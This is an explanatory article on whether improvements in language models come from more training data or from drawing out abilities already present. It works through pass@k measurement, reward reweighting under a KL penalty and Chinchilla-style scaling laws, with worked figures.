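# Scaling Laws Versus Elicitation: Does Added Data Expand What AI Models Can Do, or Draw Out Abilities Already Present?

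## Two explanations of AI progress

Language models are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other widely used AI systems. Each generation can do more than the one before, and researchers disagree about where the improvement comes from. Developers train successive models on more and better text with more computation, which the field calls scaling. Developers and users also keep finding better ways to use existing models, such as clearer instructions, small amounts of further training, more room to work through a problem, and software that lets the models search the web or run programs. When such a change brings out an ability the model already had, researchers call it elicitation. Scaling and elicitation usually advance together, and both raise test scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress comes from each.

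### How developers train a language model

A language model predicts the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training, and it usually has 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). The model assigns a probability to every token on the list based on the text so far. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", it might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller probabilities to thousands of others. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the draw is partly random, the same model can get a question right on one attempt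 and wrong on the next.

A new model starts with random parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers (also called weights) that determine its predictions. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of text and compare its probabilities at each position with the token that comes next. The penalty, or loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If "participants" comes next, the loss is about 2.5 for a model that gave it 8% and about 1.6 for one that gave it 20%. An automatic procedure then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the next token. Predicting well takes more than grammar, though. For example, a model can predict the last line of a worked sum by doing the arithmetic.

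*K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. About 10 trillion tokens in the pretraining data were synthetic, meaning generated by language models. Pretraining used most of the training compute (the total amount of arithmetic), which grows with the number of active parameters and the number of tokens. The team also attributes most of the model's knowledge to pretraining.

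They then continued next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents, code, worked reasoning and records of models using tools to carry out tasks. Developers call this stage mid-training. Some writers count it as late pretraining and others as early post-training, which complicates the debate slightly because the same gain can support either explanation, depending on the definition.

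Pretraining produces a base model, though researchers often also use the term for a model that has been through mid-training. A base model continues text. Given the line "Explain photosynthesis in simple terms", it may explain photosynthesis, or it may continue with a list of similar requests, because many web pages list such requests one after another.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on requests paired with good responses, using the same loss as before. The amount of data varies enormously. Barolo notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained on roughly 13,000 human-written demonstrations. The K2 team used 330 billion tokens at this stage for their largest model.

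In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score can come from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum has the right result. Researchers call training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The K2 team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of their largest model, for areas such as search and scientific reasoning, then merged them and fine-tuned the result.

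Fine-tuning can use text from outside the model, whereas reinforcement learning uses only the model's own attempts and whatever its tools and environment return. If every attempt at a problem fails, a simple right-or-wrong check gives the procedure nothing to reinforce.

### What happens when someone uses a model

After training ends, a model's parameters normally stay fixed, but people can still change the text it receives and how other software uses its output.

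The prompt is the text the model receives: a question, perhaps with instructions, examples or a document to work from. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. Barolo gives a mechanical reason why it helps. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers at once can do very little computation on the problem. Each written step adds another pass, and later passes can use the earlier steps. At first, users had to prompt for a chain of thought, typically by including worked examples. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to write one unasked.

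A harness is the software around the model. Liu gives the common definition of an AI agent as a model plus a harness. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as one for a literature search, the harness does the search, appends the results to the text and lets the model continue. It may also store notes, run several copies of the model and determine when the work is finished.

In Rethlas, a harness that Liu describes, one copy of the model writes a proof and another copy, starting fresh, checks it. This repeats until the checker finds no errors or gaps. On one algebra problem, GPT-5.5 Pro produced a wrong proof through its ordinary web interface, while GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas produced a correct one in 44 minutes. Someone who builds such systems selected this case, so it doesn't show how often a harness makes the difference, but it does show that a result can change a good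 deal without further training.

### The data view and the elicitation view

According to the data view, a model can do what it learned from its training data, and it improves when developers give it data from which it can learn something more. After many training runs, Betker, then at OpenAI, wrote in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) that models approximate their datasets to a striking degree. In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Leandro von Werra of the AI company Hugging Face traces gaps in ability to gaps in data.

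Jack Morris makes the historical case for data in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. Morris lists four breakthroughs, each tied to a source of data that researchers had not used at scale before. Deep neural networks took off with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, let researchers train on the text of the web. Training on human preferences added people's judgements of what good text is, and reasoning models added results from automatic checkers. The learning methods were mostly decades old. Morris also points to a group that spent about a year on a rival to the transformer and got roughly equal performance on the same data, which suggests that the dataset may limit performance. The history is suggestive, but it does not cleanly separate the effect of data from that of method, because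 somebody still had to find a method that could learn from each new source.

A more direct argument for the data view is that later training often cannot make up for what pretraining left out. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that saw only error-free mathematical solutions in pretraining. The model had not learned to correct errors, and post-training came too late to teach it this skill. The data view can also account for reinforcement learning. On Morris's account, an automatic checker is another source of data because it supplies information about which answers are right.

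On the elicitation view, pretraining gives a model far more ability than ordinary use shows, and much apparent progress comes from drawing that ability out. The argument starts from the pretraining objective, which rewards likely text regardless of quality. Because the web contains both careful and careless proofs, a model that predicts both well will often write a careless one even when it could have written a careful one. On this view, a prompt, a little fine-tuning or a round of reinforcement learning mostly steers the model towards the better text it could already write.

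Nathan Lambert, who has worked on post-training for open models, describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviours in the base model, in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a similar lesson about harnesses in *Import AI 438* (2025), writing that today's systems are "under-elicited and more powerful than they appear". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that fine-tuning on a few examples teaches a model to write out reasoning that it could already do, and that no amount of post-training can elicit an ability that pretraining never supplied.

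That last claim brings the two views closer than their slogans suggest. If pretraining limits what a model can do, then the abilities that elicitation draws out originally came from data. The remaining disagreement is over whether this year's model beats last year's because developers added new abilities or because they drew out more of the existing ones, and over how much ability is still unused.

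### One improvement that fits both

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on the way a model's response begins. They studied Olmo-3-7B, a base model with about seven billion parameters whose makers have released its training data. In one arithmetic problem, 834 students take music and make up two-thirds of a school, and the model must work out how many students attend (1,251). The model gives a short answer when its response opens with the word "Answer", but works through the problem first when its response opens with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay".

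On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base model got 42% right on a single attempt. When Wang and colleagues supplied the two-token "Okay" opening and let the model write the rest, accuracy rose to 78%. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Longer answers alone do not explain the gain, since some other openings made responses about twice as long but left accuracy below the unaided model's.

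This is close to an ideal case for the elicitation view. The model's parameters did not change, so the two tokens cannot have taught it any mathematics. Reinforcement learning seems to have had much the same effect, but more slowly. In their own training run, Wang and colleagues found that it raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 14% to 65%. Beyond the first few tokens, the trained and base models made similar predictions when given the same preceding text.

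On the data view, "Okay" works because 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the mid-training data begin with that word. To test this, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of those data and repeated the mid-training. The change raised the score of responses that opened with "Chicken" from 2.4% to 37.2%, almost level with the 38.3% for "Okay". Training data had therefore made a word with no connection to reasoning trigger careful reasoning. The last two scores are well below 78% because these runs used a tenth of the usual mid-training data.

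The chicken experiment explains where the switch came from, which is a narrower question than where the model's mathematical ability came from. "Okay" still worked after the researchers removed it from the mid-training data, and it had already raised accuracy before mid-training began, so the switch comes partly from pretraining. The two explanations also apply to different comparisons. The gain from adding the opening to the same model is elicitation, but data may well explain the gain over an earlier model that had never seen worked reasoning. The result also provides little evidence about problems that a model never solves, since this one was already getting 42% right.

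Other improvements are easier to classify. Barolo notes that GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with training data that ended in September 2024. No prompt could draw reliable news of the months after that cutoff out of its parameters. A harness with web search could supply the news, but the information would come from outside the model.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, advise against using the name of a training method to judge whether it elicits or creates a capability. Fine-tuning may only make familiar behaviour more reliable, and reinforcement learning may produce new behaviour if it involves enough search or outside help. They ask instead whether a change stays within or enlarges a model's accessible support, which is roughly what the model can practically produce on a limited budget.

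*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) similarly argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do, and its experiments show both processes in a single case. Qu trained small models on artificial tasks that required them to combine simple operations. Some models could perform every operation reliably but gained nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution. Training on a modest number of examples of how to combine the operations made complete solutions possible, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains by making those solutions reliable.

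A forecaster needs to know how much each source contributes because they have different limits. New data can help for as long as developers can find or generate useful material and afford to train on it, while elicitation from a given model stops helping once that model's abilities are fully used. The two also produce gains at different speeds, since pretraining a new frontier model takes resources that only a few companies have, whereas a harness often costs little to build and spreads freely once people know how to make it, as Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*.

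## How to tell a new ability from one already present

Suppose a model fails at some kind of problem, then succeeds after further training. To judge whether the training added the ability, researchers need to know what the earlier model could do, and that depends heavily on what they mean by "could".

In the loosest sense, a model can solve a problem if it gives any correct solution a probability above zero. Almost every model meets this standard, because the last step in a language model's prediction, the softmax function, gives every token in its vocabulary a positive probability. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even a program picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, though not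 in any feasible number of attempts. With 100,000 possible tokens, it would write a particular 100-token proof about once in 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts. By this definition, an untrained model would already have every ability, and no training could add one.

Under the strictest meaning, a model can do only what it does on its first attempt. This would count too many gains as new abilities, including Olmo-3-7B's gain from the two-token "Okay" opening.

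### Accessible support and its four regions

Li and Liu place accessible support between these extremes. It is the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within limits on sampling, search and training, including a limit on how far training may move the model from its starting point. They offer it as a diagnostic idea and do not prescribe one way to calculate it, so anyone who uses it has to state the limits. They then divide possible behaviours into four regions.

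A behaviour in a *basin* appears under ordinary sampling. Following instructions and keeping to a format are often in a basin, and post-training only makes them more reliable. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may have much the same effect on these behaviours.

A behaviour in the *tail* rarely appears in a single attempt but does appear over many. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports an example from factual recall. Models trained with reinforcement learning clearly outperformed the same models without that training when each had up to 64 attempts at a question, but the lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. The models without the training apparently already held many of the facts but seldom produced them.

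A behaviour behind a *barrier* requires a run of unlikely steps. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, it will produce a complete solution about once in ten billion attempts. If something checks each step and keeps the successes, the model needs only about ten tries per step, or a hundred in all. Search, tools and rewards for intermediate steps can help in this way. Li and Liu treat such gains as creation because the model can now reach solutions that ordinary sampling would not. Qu's small models, which at first never produced a complete solution, faced such a barrier.

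Training cannot draw out behaviour that is *outside the support*. Li and Liu define such behaviour as having a probability of zero, but a softmax never assigns exactly zero, so in practice the term covers cases where the model lacks the information it needs. For example, a model asked which of two teams won a match played after its training data end may well be right half the time, but only by guessing.

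The same behaviour can fall in a different region when the test changes. For example, many researchers use a sampling setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step. This can make a solution impossible to sample even though the model gives it a positive probability.

### What reward training does to a rare answer

In one common form of reinforcement learning, developers reward good responses and subtract a penalty when the model moves away from its base version. Mathematics gives the ideal result of this training exactly. Let p(y) be the base model's probability of producing response y, q(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from p, multiplied by a number β that sets its strength. Training looks for the q that maximises

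average of [R(y) − β ln(q(y)/p(y))],

where the average is over responses drawn from q. To find it, define a candidate

q\*(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives R(y) = β ln(q\*(y)/p(y)) + β ln Z. When this replaces R(y) in the first expression, p cancels out and leaves

β ln Z − β × average of ln(q(y)/q\*(y)).

The remaining average is the KL divergence between q and q\*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Since Z does not depend on q, the best choice is q = q\*. The new probability of a response is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(R/β). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a belief, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

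If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, with β = 0.1, training multiplies the probability of each right answer by exp(10), or about 22,026, before the division by Z. If right answers had a total probability of 0.001, their new share is 22.03/(22.03 + 0.999), or about 0.96. If they started at 0.00000001, they end at about 0.0002 and are still rare. Reweighting alone can produce a sudden jump in a score, which is why Li and Liu warn against reading such a jump as a new ability.

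However, the formula sets no fixed minimum probability that an answer must start with to become likely. Halving β to 0.05 raises the factor to about 485 million, and the answer that started at a probability of 0.00000001 ends at 0.83. Some developers leave out the penalty. Korbak and colleagues explain that the ideal result then puts all the probability on the responses with the highest reward, however rare they were at first.

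Real training falls short of this ideal because it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. A common method draws only a small group of attempts each time. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that 92% of groups of eight contain no right answer when the success rate is 0.01, and 99% when it is 0.001. Updates from other problems also change the same parameters and may make the rare right answer even rarer.

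The formula predicts that a model will improve equally on two problems that it initially solves at the same rate, and this prediction often fails too. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) describes two competition problems that a base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. The formula can help estimate how much reweighting could achieve, but it is poor at predicting what a given training run will do.

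### Measuring what a model can reach

The usual measure of reach is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1−p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k.

If a model solves a problem with probability 0.01 on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 0.92. If the probability per attempt is 0.0001, that chance is only 0.025. For a whole benchmark, researchers average these chances over the problems.

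The average share of problems solved within several attempts can distinguish models that score the same on one attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% on one attempt. With ten attempts, the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%.

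Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard method with Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. They draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate is

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct one. With ten samples, one of them correct, and k = 5, the estimate is 0.5, because half of all sets of five include the correct sample. Putting the observed rate of 0.1 straight into the earlier formula would give 0.41, and on average this shortcut comes out too low.

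Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems on one attempt and 70.2% within 100 attempts. The second figure applies only if something can recognise a correct program, which Chen and colleagues compare to an oracle that knows the tests in advance. A user without such a check would do worse, but it is reasonable to assume one when asking what a model is able to produce.

Pass@k and the reweighting formula draw the boundary in different places, as the following calculation shows for β = 0.1.

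| Success rate before training | Chance of a right answer in 256 attempts | Success rate after ideal reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.996 |
| 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| 0.0001 | 0.025 | 0.69 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.000003 | 0.0002 |

If a model answers a question correctly about once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 256 attempts would almost certainly find no correct answers, yet reweighting its outputs could make it right more than two times in three. Someone who relied on that test would report a new ability when training had only amplified an existing one.

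### Practical tests

Drawing many samples from the earlier model is still the most direct test. If the model produces valid solutions at a useful rate, the ability was already present. If every attempt fails, that only sets an upper limit on the success rate, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all of 256 attempts about 8% of the time. The sampling settings also need to suit the number of attempts. For one Codex model, the best temperature, which controls how varied the samples are, was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100.

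Researchers can also train the earlier model on just a few dozen examples. So few examples cannot contain much mathematics, so if they bring a broad improvement in mathematics, most of the ability must have come from earlier training. If they fail to bring one, the result is harder to interpret because other examples might have worked. Some researchers measure how much a model needs to be given by looking for the shortest program that brings it to a given score.

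Sampling and light training can give different answers about whether an ability is already present, because a model can sometimes solve a problem yet improve on it only slowly with training. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) re-examined mathematics problems that earlier researchers had called unlearnable because a small model sometimes solved them but barely improved with training. They found that the model did improve on these problems, at about a third of its rate on problems labeled "learnable".

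A further test is whether the gain transfers to new tasks. A model that improves only on the kind of problem used in training may have learned a narrow trick or memorised answers. Transfer shows that the model has a more general skill, but not whether training created that skill or drew it out, so researchers also need to sample the earlier model on the same new tasks. These tasks should be problems the model cannot have seen, either because they are newer than its training data or because a program generates them. The evidence that training created the ability is strongest when the earlier model fails across many varied samples and still fails after light training, while the later one solves fresh problems reliably and by valid steps.

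### Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning

A model given enough attempts at a problem can reach the right answer by guessing, which can be mistaken for ability. Many of these studies use AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts each. Dragoi and colleagues give a more extreme example, a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. The model they started from solved all of them when given 8,192 attempts per problem.

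One proposed measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1−τ)^(k−1). For k = 256, 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so pass@256 hardly depends on whether a model solves a problem reliably. On test problems unlike those in training, the starting model solved 1.1% of problems in at least 80% of its attempts, while versions trained with reinforcement learning did so for 12% to 23%.

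Elicitation makes rare successes reliable, so that gap does not show that training created anything. To rule out luck, a threshold only needs to be clearly above the success rate of guessing. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a simpler approach and keeps k at 32 or below. This reduces lucky hits but misses many problems the model rarely solves. At a success rate of 1%, 32 attempts find a right answer little more than a quarter of the time. Guessing matters less for programming problems, since a random program will almost never pass a full set of tests.

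A model may also reach the right answer through wrong steps. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if a second language model also judged the reasoning correct. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with the trained model at large k when only answers counted, but the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 when the reasoning counted too. The effect was weaker on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on a third that included many physics problems.

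Yue and colleagues checked reasoning by hand and judged the base model more favorably. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On AIME, they found one for five of six problems, after excluding a seventh because the solution skipped steps. The school-level result is good evidence of real ability on problems the model rarely solves, but six problems are too few to be conclusive for AIME.

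The automatic judge can also miss errors. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found that GPT-4o and two open models were poor at spotting faulty steps in solutions with right answers. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by using a newer reasoning model, running it several times on each solution and checking some of its verdicts by hand, but some doubt remains. Wang, Yang and colleagues also had people read solutions, and found that faulty ones made up a larger share of the right answers on harder problems and did not go away with more samples. Scores based on answers alone are therefore least trustworthy on the hard problems that matter most for this debate. Formal proofs avoid this difficulty because a computer checks every line, but they can be used only when someone can state the problem in a formal language.

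### A boundary that moves with the budget

Zhou sorts problems into bands by the base model's success rate, and counts a problem as out of reach if the model has a 40% chance or less of solving it in 256 attempts. That cutoff is a success rate of about one in 500 per attempt. With 1,024 attempts, the same rule would put the cutoff at about one in 2,000. Zhou accepts that such thresholds are "not fundamental constants".

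Small samples make the line between new and existing abilities imprecise as well as movable. Chakma and colleagues tested a model on 218 hard problems that had earned no reward in at least one of five training runs. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the model solved 116 of them at least once. They also repeatedly listed the problems that were hard for the same model. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, the overlap between two lists was only 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 means identical. They project that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 attempts.

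Even 1,024 attempts at a problem can fail to show that a model is able to solve it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on mathematics appeared to cut the number of AIME 2024 problems a model could solve from 27 to 25 out of 30. The base model had solved one of the two lost problems three times and the other only once. If its true success rate on the latter was one in 1,024, a model with exactly the same ability would fail every attempt in a fresh set of 1,024 37% of the time.

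Apparent gains need the same caution. On one programming problem, a model trained on mathematics and code succeeded in 74 of 1,024 attempts, while its base model never did. The difference is far too large to be sampling noise, so training clearly helped. But a base model with a success rate of one in a thousand would fail all 1,024 attempts more than a third of the time, and training could easily raise that rate to 7% by reweighting outputs the model could already produce. We therefore can't tell from this result whether training created the ability or elicited it.

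The length limit on each response matters too. Yang compared a trained model with its base on the same 1,000 problems. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the trained model stayed ahead at every k, but at about 32,000 it clearly fell behind at large k. The shorter limit had cut off 31% of the base model's responses. A claim about what a model can do should therefore state the number of attempts, the length limit, the sampling settings and, for agents, the number of tool-use rounds.

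### A difference of kind or of degree

If researchers measure ability by success rate, the difference between a new ability and one already present is a matter of degree, and no particular rate marks where an ability begins. The practical differences can still be large. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a model needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of at least one right answer. At one in a hundred million, it needs about 69 million. Once researchers set a limit on the number of attempts, they can usually classify both cases with confidence, and will disagree mainly about problems with success rates in between.

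A difference in where the information comes from is closer to a difference of kind. No amount of sampling can turn a guess about last night's match into knowledge of the result, but a news report can. Barriers are the hardest cases to classify. A search procedure that checks each step may add no facts about the subject and leave the parameters unchanged, yet in the ten-step example it cuts the work from ten billion attempts to a hundred. Li and Liu call this creation because ordinary sampling would never succeed, but someone who includes search in the original budget could just as reasonably call it elicitation.

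## What scaling laws say about added data

If the data view is right, a model should get better when developers train it on more text. Scaling laws are the most systematic measurements of whether it does. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's loss to its number of parameters (N), the number of tokens it trains on (D) and the compute used. The loss is the average penalty for the model's next-token predictions on text it has not seen before. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so training a given model on ten times the tokens takes ten times the compute. Developers fit these formulas to small runs and use them to plan large ones.

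### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The scaling laws that first shaped the field came mainly from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss follows a power law, so each doubling of a factor such as parameters or data lowers the loss by the same percentage, as long as nothing else limits the model. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data cut it by about 6%. They advised spending most extra compute on bigger models, with about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens for ten times the compute.

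Many developers did roughly that. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters and is usually lowered gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, so their figures for short runs came from models whose learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they needed to and distorted the comparison.

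To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training used about as much compute as Gopher's, but Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. A better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) may have helped a little, but this is still some of the most direct evidence for the data view, because neither more parameters nor more compute can explain the improvement.

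### What ten times the data buys

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the cost of having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the cost of training on a finite amount of text.

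For a model of Chinchilla's size, the parameter term is 0.0835 however much data it gets. The data term is 0.1632 at 1.4 trillion tokens and 0.0856 at 14 trillion, which is close to the 15.1 trillion used to pretrain K2-Horizon. Training on ten times the data, which takes ten times the compute, therefore lowers the total loss by 4%, from 1.937 to 1.859.

The fall may be smaller still. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original runs from the coloured points in a published figure and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding the constants had made the fit worse. Their version is

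L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

| 70 billion parameters | Constants from Hoffmann and colleagues | Constants from Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Loss at 14 trillion tokens | 1.859 | 1.931 |
| Fall | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| Loss with unlimited data | 1.773 | 1.899 |

The refit also removes an inconsistency. The original constants imply that a model like Chinchilla should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, which is close to what the new constants give.

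Both columns extrapolate far beyond the training runs they are based on, which had at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula describes those runs well but predicts larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute grows. The third decimal place therefore means little, though the diminishing returns are much more reliable.

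### Training on the same text again

Developers who run short of new text can go through the same text several times. Researchers call each pass an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to see what this costs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. They replaced D in the loss formula with an effective amount of data,

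D′ = U × [1 + K(1 − e^(−R/K))],

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and K is a constant that they estimated at about 15. By this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

The formula does not account for harm from repetition. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that with enough repetition, loss rises as the model fits peculiarities of the repeated text. In its simplest form, their law adds a penalty proportional to R × N/U, so the harm grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. In one test with 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, the calculated optimum was 950 million parameters and seven passes under the older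 formula, and 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under their fullest version. They trained both models, and the larger one reached a loss of 2.88, compared with 2.96 for the smaller. Strong weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, cut the penalty by about 70%.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, directly compared training on repeated text with training on new text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as new ones, on average, after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300. On a fixed collection of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for models with 127 million parameters to 4 for models with two billion. All the models in these three studies had fewer than ten billion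 parameters, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.

Training on repeated text also helps separate the effect of data from that of compute. A pass over old text uses as much compute as a pass over new text, but after enough passes it either doesn't improve the model or makes it worse. New text must therefore supply something that more compute spent on the old text cannot.

In fine-tuning, however, repeating examples can help more than adding new ones. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for the same number of updates, repeated passes over 200 worked reasoning examples improved a seven-billion-parameter model's reasoning more than a single pass over a larger set. One would expect this if the examples mainly drew out reasoning the model had already learned, but the comparison alone does not establish that.

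### Why a small fall in loss can matter

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) explains why a 4% fall in loss can be worth ten times the compute. Most of the loss is E, which no model can remove. The excess above E measures a model's own errors, and in the 70-billion-parameter example it falls from 0.247 to 0.169, or by 31%. If the number of parameters also grew tenfold, the excess would fall by half.

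One illustration is a sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A reader knows at once that "they" are the councilmen. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, when asked who feared violence. If such a choice came up once in every thousand tokens, learning to make it correctly would lower the average loss by only about 0.0007. The fall of 0.078 in the earlier example could consist of more than a hundred improvements of that size.

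A small difference in loss can matter a lot. The original formula gives a loss of 1.993 for Gopher's size and data, only 0.056 higher than Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU.

### Sudden gains inside a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a model's knowledge consists of separate units called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small procedure, such as continuing a numbered list. The model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

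Suppose the k-th most common quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(a+1), and each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. A model that has learned the first n quanta lacks all the later ones, whose shares add up to roughly a constant times 1/n^a. Its excess loss therefore falls as a smooth power law in n, even though the model learns each quantum all at once.

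On this account, more data adds abilities in order from most common to rarest. If a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a quantum, and the quantum is relevant to one training sample in a billion, the model needs a trillion samples. With ten times the data, it can learn quanta that are ten times rarer. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this account to repeated data and concludes that further passes over the same text do not let the model learn rarer quanta.

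Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training a small network on 500 artificial tasks. Each task involved determining whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. The frequency of the tasks followed a power law, so some came up far more often than others. With more data, the average loss fell smoothly, while the network learned each task abruptly, starting with the most common. The researchers built the data to have this structure, so the experiment shows only that the mechanism can produce a scaling law.

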